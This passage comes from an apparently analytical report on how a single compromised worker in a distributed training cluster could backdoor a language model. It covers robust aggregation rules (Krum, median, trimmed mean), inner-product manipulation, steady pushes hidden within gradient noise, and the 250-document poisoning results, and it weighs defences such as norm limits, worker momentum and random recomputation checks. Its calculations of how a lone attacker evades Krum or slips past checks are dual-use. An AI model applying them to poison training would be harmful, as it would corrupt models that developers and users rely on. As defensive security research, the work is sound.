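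So averaging did not protect against a backdoor that only required the model to memorise one picture, at least with 24% of workers corrupted. A trigger phrase in a language model is probably more like the square than the single picture, since it has to work with many different prompts. But this is a guess based on two tiny image classifiers, and one conference reviewer thought the experiments were too small to validate the attack. The published version of the paper by Baruch and colleagues added CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, where the backdoor did reduce ordinary accuracy.

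### Why the plain average did better

The robust rules discard values far from the centre, so the attack by Baruch and colleagues forges values close to it. With 12 corrupted workers out of 51, the trimmed mean keeps the 27 values nearest the median for each weight. At z = 0.2, all 12 forged values should be among them, which raises the attacker's share from 12/51 (24%) to 12/27 (44%). All 24 discarded values would then come from honest workers.

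Bulyan is more vulnerable because it trims twice. Its first stage chooses 27 workers, which can include all 12 corrupted ones. Its second stage averages only the three values nearest the median for each weight. Because the corrupted workers all submit the same forged value near the centre, all three could be forged.

The plain average has no such weakness. It includes the forged values at their true share and no more. Baruch and colleagues illustrate this with an attack that tried to ruin accuracy on MNIST by moving every weight by 1.5σ. With 24% of workers corrupted, the plain average moved by 1.5 × 0.24 = 0.36σ, which had only a minor effect. The same multiplication gives the shift in other cases:

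| Case | Share of workers | z | Shift in the plain average | Noise left after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on MNIST accuracy | 24% | 1.5 | 0.36σ | 0.14σ |
| Attack on CIFAR-10 accuracy | 20% | 1 | 0.20σ | 0.14σ |
| Main backdoor experiment | 24% | 0.2 | 0.05σ | 0.14σ |
| MNIST backdoor with larger z | 24% | 1 | 0.24σ | 0.14σ |
| One worker in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.5 | 0.0015σ | 0.03σ |

Even in these experiments, plain averaging gave only limited protection. In the attack on CIFAR-10 accuracy, the model lost 28% of its original accuracy with plain averaging, compared with 45% with the trimmed mean, 52% with Bulyan and 66% with Krum. This fits with a separate test in which every worker shifted its weights by 0.5σ and CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 59.6% to 28.4%. MNIST accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 89.0%. Baruch and colleagues think the workers' updates become similar sooner on an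 easy task, which leaves the attacker less variation to hide in.

The fourth row of the table matters most for backdoors. When Baruch and colleagues raised z to 1 on MNIST and gave the backdoor more weight in the loss, the model trained with plain averaging had a 100% attack success rate and 95.6% ordinary accuracy. The robust rules now did worse on ordinary images than the plain average. Averaging therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor, because it only reduces the attacker's influence in proportion to its share of workers, and 24% was a large enough share.

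One worker in 1,000 would have to send values 240 standard deviations from the mean to move the average by 0.24σ, as in the successful MNIST run. Even the 0.05σ shift used in the main backdoor experiment, which failed on CIFAR-10, would require values about 50 standard deviations from the mean. A simple per-worker norm limit would catch either.

Dividing one shift by the other overstates the difference somewhat, because σ is larger when the same batch is split among more workers. Comparing each shift with the noise left after averaging is fairer. The 24% attack at z = 1.5 produced a shift about two and a half times that noise, while one worker in 1,000 at the same z produces a shift about a twentieth of it. This makes the lone worker about 50 times weaker, instead of 240 times. These shifts are for a single step, and small shifts can accumulate over a long run.

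Baruch and colleagues didn't recommend the plain average as a defence, because one worker can defeat it by sending an update of unlimited size. They suggested that an attacker who doesn't know which rule the server uses could have one corrupted worker send such an update and use the rest for the hidden attack. A plain average with a norm limit would defend fairly well against both parts of this plan when the attacker controls a tiny share of the workers, but they didn't test that combination.

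### Krum, the exception

Krum applies a single worker's gradient without dividing it by N. If it selects the forged one, the model moves by the full zσ, whether the cluster has ten workers or ten thousand. Baruch and colleagues point out that the attacker needs a few workers to estimate the mean and spread, but only one of them has to send the forged gradient.

Krum is also likely to pick the forged gradient. It selects the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours. Suppose the honest values vary independently with standard deviation σ for each weight. The squared distance between two honest gradients is then 2σ² per weight on average, because both carry noise. A forged gradient made from the exact mean plus a shift of zσ carries no noise, so its average squared distance from an honest gradient is only (1 + z²)σ² per weight. At z = 0.2 that is 1.04σ², about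 half the honest value. In a model with a million weights, chance hardly affects these totals, and Krum would choose the forgery almost every time. A lone forgery keeps this advantage for any z below 1.

This advantage comes from knowing the mean. If the attacker estimates it from k independent gradients, the squared distance becomes (1 + 1/k + z²)σ². With k = 1, when the attacker has only its own gradient, the total is more than 2σ² and Krum ranks the honest workers higher. With k = 2 and z = 0.2, the total falls to 1.54σ². A lone worker could therefore overcome Krum without help from other workers by taking extra time to process a second slice of data.

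The experiments support this. Accuracy under Krum on CIFAR-10 fell by a third with z = 1 and 5% of the workers corrupted (two or three out of 51). Krum also performed worst of the rules in the main attacks on accuracy for both image datasets.

For a large cluster, this is mostly a warning against adopting Krum, since none of the large runs with published details uses it. Krum would also be a strange choice there because, with 1,000 workers, it discards 99.9% of the gradients at every step and updates the model using one worker's noisy gradient.

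### Later tests on larger models

Researchers have since tried the attack on bigger networks, though mostly to measure how much it reduces accuracy. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) tested it on ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million weights, using 16 machines, seven of them malicious. The main defence was centred clipping, which limits how far each worker's gradient can lie from a running estimate of the average. The result behaves like a kind of median when the limit is tight and like the plain average when it is loose. The tight limit worked best against large malicious gradients but was sensitive to the hidden attack. The paper notes that this agrees with Baruch and colleagues' finding that their attack harms median-like rules more than the mean.

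The same paper also reports pretraining ALBERT-large, a language model, on 16 machines. That test left out the hidden attack because the malicious machines would have needed an extra all-reduce among themselves at every step, which is hard to do efficiently across real machines. Coordination can therefore be a practical obstacle for a group of attackers. A single malicious worker avoids this obstacle, but it also can't crowd the centre of the submitted values with copies of its forged value.

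Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five of them corrupted. Every robust rule they tried lost accuracy compared with honest training. Results generally improved with worker momentum, where each worker sends a running average of its recent gradients. Averaging over about ten steps cuts the variance of honest gradients to a tenth and their standard deviation to about a third, so the attacker has less variation to hide in.

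The most recent test, in *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026), includes a language model of 38 million weights trained on simple children's stories. Two of the nine workers were malicious. They knew the true mean and standard deviation (σ) of the honest workers' vectors, and sent the mean minus 0.1σ. The server combined all the workers' vectors with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to them. Perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better, rose only from 11.62 to 11.63 with plain gradient descent, but from 2.55 to 2.71 with the Muon optimizer.

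The attack may not be responsible for much of that rise, because the runs without an attack had nine honest workers and the attacked runs had only seven. Two other mild attacks with different designs gave 2.71 and 2.70, so the missing workers are a likely common cause. In a longer experiment, Malinovsky and colleagues kept seven honest workers throughout and used a different small perturbation, about 0.26σ per weight, aimed against the honest gradient. Perplexity rose from 1.875 to 1.920 with Muon and from 2.27 to 2.35 with AdamW. These increases are small given that two of the nine workers (22%) were malicious.

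Malinovsky and colleagues compared the plain average with the geometric median on ResNet-18, without an attack and under three mild attacks. The plain average did at least as well in all 12 comparisons. Under a much stronger attack, accuracy fell to 36.5% with the geometric median and 10.0% with the plain average, which is no better than guessing. The researchers didn't test the plain average against the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, which is also mild.

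None of these later tests planted a backdoor, and in all of them the attacker controlled at least a fifth of the workers. The strongest direct evidence about hidden backdoors still comes from the two small image classifiers from 2019.

An operator can also look for hidden changes without comparing workers with one another. One reviewer of the paper by Baruch and colleagues pointed to DRACO, a 2018 method in which workers compute redundant gradients, so its guarantee doesn't depend on what the attacker sends. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* uses random checks instead. At each step, one or two machines recompute another machine's gradient from the same data, and the system bans a machine whose result doesn't match. With two of the 16 machines checking, the ResNet-18 model recovered from the hidden attack even though seven machines were malicious, and the system usually banned all seven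 within 150 steps. A company that controls the training data could run the same check in its own cluster. A forged gradient might look like any other worker's, but it would differ from the one its assigned data should have produced.

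## Inner-product manipulation and small pushes repeated over many steps

A change hidden within the normal variance barely moves the average in one step. But a large training run has hundreds of thousands of steps, and a compromised worker takes part in all of them, so it can push in the same direction every time. The cumulative effect depends on that direction and on how strongly the honest workers' gradients counteract the pushes.

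### Direction and the inner product

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. If the learning rate η is small, one step of plain gradient descent lowers the loss by about η times the inner product of the true gradient and the combined gradient, so training makes progress only while that inner product is positive.

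Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) pointed out in *Fall of Empires* that the guarantees for robust aggregation rules limited only the distance between a rule's output and the true gradient. Late in training the true gradient is small, so an output within the permitted distance can still point in the opposite direction. They called attacks that exploit this inner-product manipulation.

Their simplest example has five workers and one weight. Three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of the five values is −0.1, which came from an honest worker but has the opposite sign to the honest average, so the step moves the weight the wrong way.

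Xie and colleagues proved a theorem for each of two rules:

- **Median.** The honest workers outnumber the attackers by exactly one. For every weight, the true gradient is small compared with the spread σ of the honest values (with 13 honest workers, below 0.29σ). The attackers can then make the median point against the true gradient on average. Since the true gradient shrinks during training and the noise doesn't, this condition tends to hold eventually.
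- **Krum.** The honest workers outnumber the attackers by exactly three. Their gradients are all different but fairly close together. Every attacker sends the same vector, the honest average reversed and multiplied by a small number ε. These copies are at zero distance from one another, so Krum picks one of them. The theorem also needs enough honest workers, for example more than 52 if ε is 0.5.

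With a lone attacker, the median theorem would apply only in a cluster of three workers. The Krum theorem could never apply, because it requires several copies of the forged gradient and a lone attacker submits only one.

Xie and colleagues trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and started the attack only after training had made some progress. Against the median, 12 workers sent −ε times the average of the other 13. Training failed with ε at 0.1 and at 10. It stalled even with ε at 0, when the attackers sent only zeros. Against Krum, 11 attackers were enough. Training failed with a small ε and even with ε at 1, but not with a large ε.

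That explains why earlier tests missed the problem. The original tests of Krum also used a reversed gradient, but a very long one, which Krum easily rejects. The original tests of the median used mislabelled data, which probably produces false values on both sides of the honest ones.

### One worker against a plain average

Suppose N − 1 honest workers all send the true gradient g, ignoring noise, and one attacker sends −εg. (Here ε is the attacker's multiplier, and η is the learning rate.) The average is

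G = ((N − 1 − ε) / N) · g

This points backwards only if ε is greater than N − 1. With 1,000 workers, an attacker with ε = 1 leaves 99.8% of the true gradient in place, and one with ε = 10 leaves 98.9%. To reverse the step, the attacker has to send a gradient more than 999 times as long as the true one, which a per-worker norm limit would stop.

The same formula suggests plain averaging would have beaten the median in part of Xie's experiment. With 12 of 25 workers sending −0.1g, the average is 0.47g, which slows training but still moves it in the right direction. With ε at 10, the average would have reversed as well. Xie and colleagues didn't test this, because they used the plain average only as a baseline without attackers.

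### Backdoor progress as an inner product

Inner-product manipulation is meant to spoil training, whereas an attacker who wants a backdoor needs ordinary training to go well. Xie and colleagues write that they can "backdoor" the two aggregation rules, but they used no trigger and measured only general accuracy and training loss.

The arithmetic carries over if we change the loss. Let b be the gradient of the backdoor loss. Suppose the attacker adds a deviation d to its honest gradient. In one step of gradient descent, the backdoor loss falls by about

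η · ⟨b, honest average⟩ + (η/N) · ⟨b, d⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ means the inner product.

This adapts a formula from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) for estimating which training examples taught a model a particular prediction. The paper takes the inner product of each example's gradient and the gradient of the loss on that prediction, multiplies it by the learning rate and divides it by the batch size. On a small digit classifier, the estimated change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change. The formula needs adjusting for optimizers such as AdamW, but the idea is the same.

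The formula shows that a backdoor attacker doesn't have to reverse anything, so the threshold of N − 1 doesn't protect against this attack. The attacker's term only has to outweigh whatever the honest term does to the backdoor. If the trigger is a phrase that never occurs in honest text, the honest term should average close to zero, at least at first, and even a very small push makes progress. If honest text does contain the trigger, with normal continuations, the honest term becomes negative as the backdoor grows. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that backdoors on rare inputs were harder to stop. An attacker might also meet less resistance by placing the backdoor in weights that honest training rarely updates.

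### Why rules without a history fail

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that small hidden pushes can add up over time, and that no method can remove them if its result stays the same when you shuffle the gradients among the workers at each step. These methods include the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the plain average. They also include ordinary optimizer momentum (a running average of past gradients), because the optimizer applies it after combining the workers' gradients.

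The proof compares two situations. In one, every worker is honest, but the data contains rare examples with very large gradients, and the best weights depend on those examples. In the other, no such examples exist, and attackers send fake gradients that imitate them. The gradients received at each step are the same in both situations, so a method that ignores which worker sent each gradient ends up with the same weights in both, and those weights are wrong in at least one of them.

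The resulting error is at least of the order of

δσ²/μ

Here δ is the attackers' share of the workers, σ² is the variance of honest gradients, and μ measures how steeply the loss curves. More training doesn't reduce this error. The two situations differ only in that the large gradients come from various workers in the first and from the same few in the second, so a defence has to keep a history of each worker. The first situation resembles real language data, with its rare but large gradients.

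The theorem also has a condition on the number of attackers, δn, where n is the number of workers and t the number of steps:

δn ≥ 4(1 + log t)

That means 32 attackers for 1,000 steps, 51 for 100,000 steps and 60 for a million. The logarithm is there because the number of rare examples varies by chance, and the attackers have to be able to match the highest number in the whole run. Even a single step requires four attackers, so the theorem doesn't apply to a lone attacker, though this doesn't show that a lone attacker is harmless.

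Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, give a version in which the error depends on the quality of the aggregation rule. They measure that quality with a number κ, which limits how far the rule's output can be from the honest average, relative to the spread of the honest gradients. With one attacker among 1,000 workers, the best possible κ is 1/998, so the unavoidable error is tiny. But a rule with a much larger κ can have a much larger error, however few attackers there are. To prove this, they constructed a rule that stays within the limit set by κ but errs in a consistent direction at every step, so the errors add up to a steady drift.

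### Worker momentum

The defence that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed is worker momentum, in which each honest worker sends a running average of its gradients:

m(new) = β · m(old) + (1 − β) · (latest gradient)

With β = 0.9, each worker's running average covers roughly the last ten gradients, and with β = 0.99 roughly the last hundred. Averaging shrinks an honest worker's noise but not a steady malicious push, so the push becomes easier to notice. A robust rule then combines the workers' averages.

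They proved that with this change and a suitable robust rule, training does converge. Leaving out constants, the average squared length of the true gradient falls in proportion to

√( (σ²/T) · (1/N + δ) )

over T steps. For a lone attacker δ equals 1/N, so the term in the second bracket only doubles, and the usual learning rate and momentum settings can stay the same. However, the constants are large. For centred clipping, the rule that limits each worker's distance from a running estimate, the proof gives a constant of 4,000, which Karimireddy and colleagues say they didn't try to reduce. The formula is good evidence of how the error scales, but it doesn't give a useful limit for a real run.

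The experiments are more encouraging. On CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, momentum generally helped every robust rule tested, including against inner-product manipulation by 11 of the workers. Centred clipping performed almost as well as training without attackers, against both that attack and the within-variance attack from *A Little Is Enough*.

Momentum doesn't fix errors caused by differences between the workers' data, because those errors don't average out over time. Ruan and colleagues proved that this part of the error remains. In their tests with four attackers among 17 workers, momentum helped in every case but a gap remained. Malinovsky and colleagues also combined worker momentum with a robust rule, and had eight of 25 workers attack with inner-product manipulation. Their image network, trained with the Muon optimizer, reached 69.1% accuracy when the workers' data differed strongly, and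 86.9% and 90.1% in two settings where the data was more alike. Momentum should work fairly well in a cluster that assigns text to workers at random, because such a cluster is closer to the settings with similar data.

Worker momentum makes no difference under a plain average, though. Averaging the workers' momentum gives the same result as averaging their gradients first and then applying momentum, so the attacker's share of the update is unchanged. An operator would also need a rule, or at least a check, that handles each worker separately.

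### Attackers that switch identity

Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledged that worker momentum relies on the same workers being malicious throughout. If different workers can misbehave at every step, each worker's history becomes useless and their impossibility result applies to every method.

*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) showed that much less switching is enough to defeat momentum. After a malicious worker becomes honest, its running average still contains its earlier false gradients, so attackers can contaminate all the running averages at once by changing which workers misbehave. The paper's attack does this with about √T switches in a run of T steps, or about 1,000 switches in a million steps.

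In a test on handwritten digits, eight of 17 workers were malicious, and the attacker switched to a different set of eight at regular intervals. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed when the switch came every 100 steps, but momentum with β = 0.9 still worked well when it came every 20 steps. A longer memory therefore protects better against an attacker that keeps the same workers but worse against one that switches.

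Dorfman and colleagues' alternative avoids relying on long gradient histories. At each step, a random draw decides how many gradients every worker computes, usually a few but occasionally many. Large samples reduce the noise that can conceal an attack, and the method combines small and large samples to remove most of the attackers' bias. It remained stable on the digits at every switching rate tested. On CIFAR-10, momentum did slightly better than this method in the mildest of three settings and much worse in the other two, where attackers were sometimes in the majority.

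This objection matters less for a lone worker. An attacker with one compromised server can start and stop attacking, but can't move to another server. To switch identity, it would have to control several servers or alter different workers' messages on the network. A company that owns its cluster can also keep a history for each physical machine, so a server keeps its record when it moves to a new position in the run.

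### How a steady push compares with noise

The calculations from here on are new, not results from these papers. They describe a lone worker under a plain average with no history.

Take a single weight, and let σ be the standard deviation of an honest worker's gradient for that weight. The attacker adds zσ to its gradient at every step, always in the same direction. This moves the average by zσ/N each time, so after T steps the pushes add up to Tzσ/N. The averaged noise has a standard deviation of σ/√N at each step, but its sum over T steps has one of only σ√(T/N). Dividing the total push by the accumulated noise gives

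(Tzσ/N) / (σ√(T/N)) = z√(T/N)

The learning rate multiplies both and cancels out.

| Workers (N) | Steps (T) | Push relative to noise, z = 1 | Push relative to noise, z = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 2 |

A push that is negligible in one step, if repeated in the same direction, exceeds the accumulated noise after N/z² steps. This is well within the length of a large run, so noise alone won't hide or cancel the attack. But the push may still be too weak to plant a backdoor, because random drift in the weights is mostly harmless and a drift ten times as large might still be far too small.

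The calculation leaves out several things:

- **A changing target.** The direction that helps the backdoor changes as the model learns, so early and late pushes only partly add up. This makes the attacker's job harder.
- **Many weights.** The attacker can push every weight at once in a fixed pattern, and then only noise along that pattern competes with it. If the noise were independent from weight to weight, the ratio would grow by the square root of the number of weights, or 1,000 times for a million weights. Real gradient noise isn't independent like this, so the gain is probably smaller, but it could still be large.
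- **Rare large gradients.** A value of z around 1 assumes that honest gradients rarely go far beyond σ. Dorfman and colleagues put the bias that attackers can hide at about σ√δ per step. For one worker in 1,000, that is 0.03σ, about 30 times the shift at z = 1. The worker would have to send values of around 30σ, which could pass as honest only if honest workers sometimes sent them too.
- **The optimizer.** AdamW and Muon transform the averaged gradient, which can make a small, consistent push count for more or less than it does here.

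An operator who compared the workers' running averages could notice a steady push long before it mattered. Averaged over K steps, an honest worker's noise for one weight has a standard deviation of σ/√K. With z = 1, the malicious push is four times that after 16 steps, whatever the size of the cluster. In a cluster of 1,000 workers, the push takes 1,000 steps to match the noise in the shared model. An attacker could respond by pushing less often or changing direction, but this would also slow the attack.

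### Where the push settles and how it fades

The ratio above treats the weight as free to drift forever. Usually, honest training pulls it back.

The simplest model of this is a quadratic loss, ½hx², where x is the weight's distance from its best value and h is the curvature. The honest gradient is hx, so the pull grows with distance. The weight stops drifting when the pull equals the attacker's push of zσ/N, which happens at an offset of

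x = zσ/(Nh)

After the attacker stops, the honest workers' gradients multiply the remaining offset by (1 − ηh) at each step, so the offset fades towards zero. The next table compares a steep and a nearly flat direction for one worker in 1,000, with z = 1, σ = 1 and η = 0.01. These values are illustrative and were not measured on a language model.

| | Steep (h = 1) | Nearly flat (h = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
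| Final offset | 0.001 | 1 |
| Steps to build up half of it | 69 | 69,000 |
| Steps for half to fade afterwards | 69 | 69,000 |
| Final offset relative to noise | 0.45 | 14 |

In the steep direction, the offset from the push never exceeds the noise, and any effect disappears within a few hundred steps. The offset in the nearly flat direction is 1,000 times larger, but it takes 1,000 times longer to build and lasts 1,000 times longer. A lone worker therefore has the best chance in directions that barely affect the loss on honest text, which a rare trigger is likely to involve.

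*On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (2020) shows that with a constant bias, gradient descent only gets to within some distance of a solution, which depends on the size of the bias. It gets that close in a finite number of steps, after which further training doesn't help.

The quadratic model is probably most misleading about permanence. In a quadratic, the honest pull always brings the weight back to the same place. A real network's loss has many low points, and a push might carry the weights to one where the backdoor is present and training on ordinary text doesn't move them away. The offset would then stay after the attacker stopped. The model also keeps the learning rate constant, whereas large runs usually lower it towards the end. This slows the fading, so an offset still present at that stage may remain. But many runs use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly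 at every step and so provides some pull even in flat directions.

Faulty hardware gives some evidence of how small errors build up. In silent data corruption, a chip returns wrong results without an error message, which makes it an accidental Byzantine worker. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared language models trained on each of 15 faulty servers, which a cloud provider had taken out of service, with the same models trained on a healthy server. The gradient error in any single step was at most 5.1% of the length of the correct gradient. Over many steps, however, the weights drifted away from those on the healthy server, even though the pretraining loss stayed similar. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) studied intermittent faults in models of up to 1.3 billion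 parameters and also found lasting differences in the weights. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some errors fade while others bias later updates and persist, and that the largest immediate errors aren't always the most harmful.

This roughly fits the difference between steep and flat directions, but it is only weak evidence about backdoors. Ma and colleagues trained each model on a single server, so nothing diluted the errors. Averaging with 999 healthy servers would have reduced a 5.1% error to about 0.005%. The faults also had no target. Even a tiny random difference can leave two training runs with different weights, but to plant a backdoor, an attacker has to make the weights drift towards one particular behaviour.

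## The 250-document experiment and one worker's share of the data

A small push repeated over many steps can outgrow the noise in training, but this doesn't tell us how much pushing it takes to plant a backdoor. Experiments on data poisoning, in which an attacker slips documents into the training text, measure this more directly. They don't involve corrupted workers, but a worker that secretly trains on poisoned text sends the same gradient as an honest worker that happened to receive that text. We can therefore compare the amount of poisoned text an attacker needs with the amount of text one worker processes.

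### 250 documents at every model size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest size and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training text and trained three models for each combination.

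Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a short trigger tag and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to train a model to produce gibberish after the tag and write normally otherwise. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says gibberish is easy to measure during pretraining. Researchers have to fine-tune a model before they can reliably test many other backdoors, such as one that makes it write insecure code.

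To measure success, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test excerpts with and without the tag, and compared the perplexity of the results. Random tokens are hard to predict, so gibberish has high perplexity. If the tag raised perplexity by more than 50, the text had visibly broken down.

The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model still learned the backdoor, even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

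Anthropic's charts also show that in the runs with 250 documents, the backdoor began to emerge after the models had trained on roughly 110 to 190 of them, and it emerged latest in the smallest model. In the runs with 500, it began to emerge after about 100 to 125 documents in all four model sizes. This backdoor therefore seems to need slightly more than 100 documents, which would explain why the runs with 100 failed.

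### How the poison was spread, and how it faded

Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger phrase. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open family of models whose developers published saved copies from throughout training. They resumed training from the halfway point, with poisoned documents making up between 0.1% and 5% of the text. Success again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen and hardly at all on their share of the text. The lowest share, 0.1%, equals one worker's share of the data among 1,000 workers.

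The amount of clean text the model had already trained on also made little difference. The researchers took copies of the model from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and just before the end, then trained each at the same learning rate on batches consisting entirely of poison. Four batches gave a high attack success rate in all three.

When poisoned samples filled half of a batch instead of a tenth, the model had to see more of them in total to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on the poison, so ten poisoned samples in one update would have less effect than the same ten spread over ten updates. That would suit a lone worker, which can add a little poison to every batch but can never fill one.

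Once the backdoor's success rate was close to 100%, the researchers continued training on only clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they tried only three mixtures and saw no clear pattern. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was still the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

In a separate run with five poisoned batches near the end of training, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in clean steps removed about the same amount. A backdoor spread over steep and flat directions of the loss would fade like this, with the parts in steep directions going first, although the study didn't test that explanation.

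The 72 main models received poisoned data until the end of training, so they are a better guide to a worker that stays compromised throughout the run than to one that the operator replaces halfway.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They fitted this formula, where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones:

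attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−(0.86^β))

By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit their data equally well, so the form of the equation matters less than how little the required number of poisoned examples increases.

The learning rate mattered much more. In the experiment that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to switch languages, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. In the Llama runs with a falling learning rate, poison placed only at the end didn't work. Large pretraining runs also lower the learning rate towards the end, so a worker's poison would probably have less effect then.

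### From documents to a worker

In a run of 260 billion tokens, one worker in 1,000 processes 260 million. The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or about 420,000 in total, so the worker would have to replace only about one token in 620 of its share to include them all. Even one worker in 100,000 would process 2.6 million tokens, about six times the amount needed.

This comparison is an inference, because Souly and colleagues poisoned data, not a worker. It is a small inference, though, because their training runs already diluted the poison by averaging each poisoned document's gradient with those of all the other text in the batch. In a batch of two million tokens, about the size used for Pythia, a document of 1,680 tokens supplies 0.08% of the gradient, the same share as one worker in 1,200.

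A worker that swaps its text also doesn't need to multiply its gradient. Random tokens are hard to predict, so a slice full of gibberish might produce an unusually long or odd gradient. But a worker with 8,192 tokens per step could fit one poisoned document into about a fifth of its slice and fill the rest with clean text. That the resulting gradient would pass a per-worker norm limit is a reasonable guess, but the study didn't measure gradient lengths.

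There are some complications:

- **Batch size.** Each document counts for less in a bigger batch. Llama 3's batches of 16 million tokens were about eight times the size of Pythia's. If the number of documents needed grew in proportion, one worker in 1,000 would still process about 77 times as much text as it needed.
- **Access to the whole model.** To compute a gradient on different text, a worker needs all the model's layers. A single GPU in Nvidia's arrangement fetches them anyway. A server in Llama 3's main stage held only a sixteenth of the layers, so an attacker there would need control of a whole replica or a separate copy of the current weights.
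- **Random checks.** An operator who recomputes a worker's gradient from its assigned text would expose the swap. But an attacker who matched the experiment at one document per step would cheat in only 250 steps. Checking a random one in 1,000 gradients would catch it with a probability of 1 − 0.999^250, or 22%. Checking one in 100 would raise that to 92%.

A compromised worker has a large advantage over someone who poisons web pages, because it doesn't have to get its documents posted online or past the data filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a comment an attacker tries to post on a random web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training set. Many pages don't take comments, and filters remove much of the rest. At that rate, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned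 documents into the training set.

If a worker swaps its text in memory, the dataset also stays clean, so the developer can't find the swapped text by searching it. Anthropic's argument that data poisoning somewhat favours defenders depends on that search, since the attacker has to choose the documents first and the developer can check the dataset afterwards.

### Why a count may matter more than a share

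The most likely explanation is that clean text barely counteracts the backdoor. Text without the trigger contributes almost nothing, on average, to the formula for backdoor progress. Another billion clean tokens therefore adds training steps that barely affect the backdoor, while the effects of the poisoned documents add up.

The ratio of poison to clean text does matter when training on every clean document counteracts the change, because that ratio determines where the two effects balance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how random poison without a trigger damages a model's general ability to predict text. The damage followed a power law in the share of poison ε, C·ε^a, where the constants C and a depend on the model and the stage of training.

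DNA models may be another case where honest data interferes with a backdoor. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026) gives its threshold as a share of the data, and reports no sign of any backdoor until poison made up about 0.35% of the sequences seen so far, more than three times what one worker in 1,000 could supply. DNA has only four letters, so a given string of ten turns up by chance about once in a million positions. If honest sequences often contain the trigger followed by normal DNA, they would correct the backdoor. This explanation is a guess that the paper doesn't test.

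A secret trigger may not be necessary for the count to matter, though. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that promoted one well-known brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They report the results by share of poison. Since they used about 40 tokens per parameter, we can estimate the number of poisoned tokens as well:

| Model size | Share of poison | Poisoned tokens (estimate) | Shift towards the promoted brand |
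|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Each pair of rows has a similar number of poisoned tokens but a tenfold difference in share, and the shifts are fairly close. This suggests that the number of poisoned tokens can matter for ordinary subjects too, as long as honest text rarely contradicts the poison. It isn't proof, because larger models may learn more from the same share. Most of the shift disappeared after fine-tuning.

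Clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, had a model write 5,000 lists of numbers while under an instruction to answer in German, all for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the instruction to the fine-tuning data, the copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

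Their explanation is that the model can't tell from the poisoned lists alone whether the name matters, because every one of them contains it. The clean lists provide the contrast. In a training cluster, the honest workers would unintentionally provide it.

The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated instruction data weakened it. It still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. All the language-model tests were fine-tuning runs on models of up to eight billion parameters.

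### What Adam does with rare tokens

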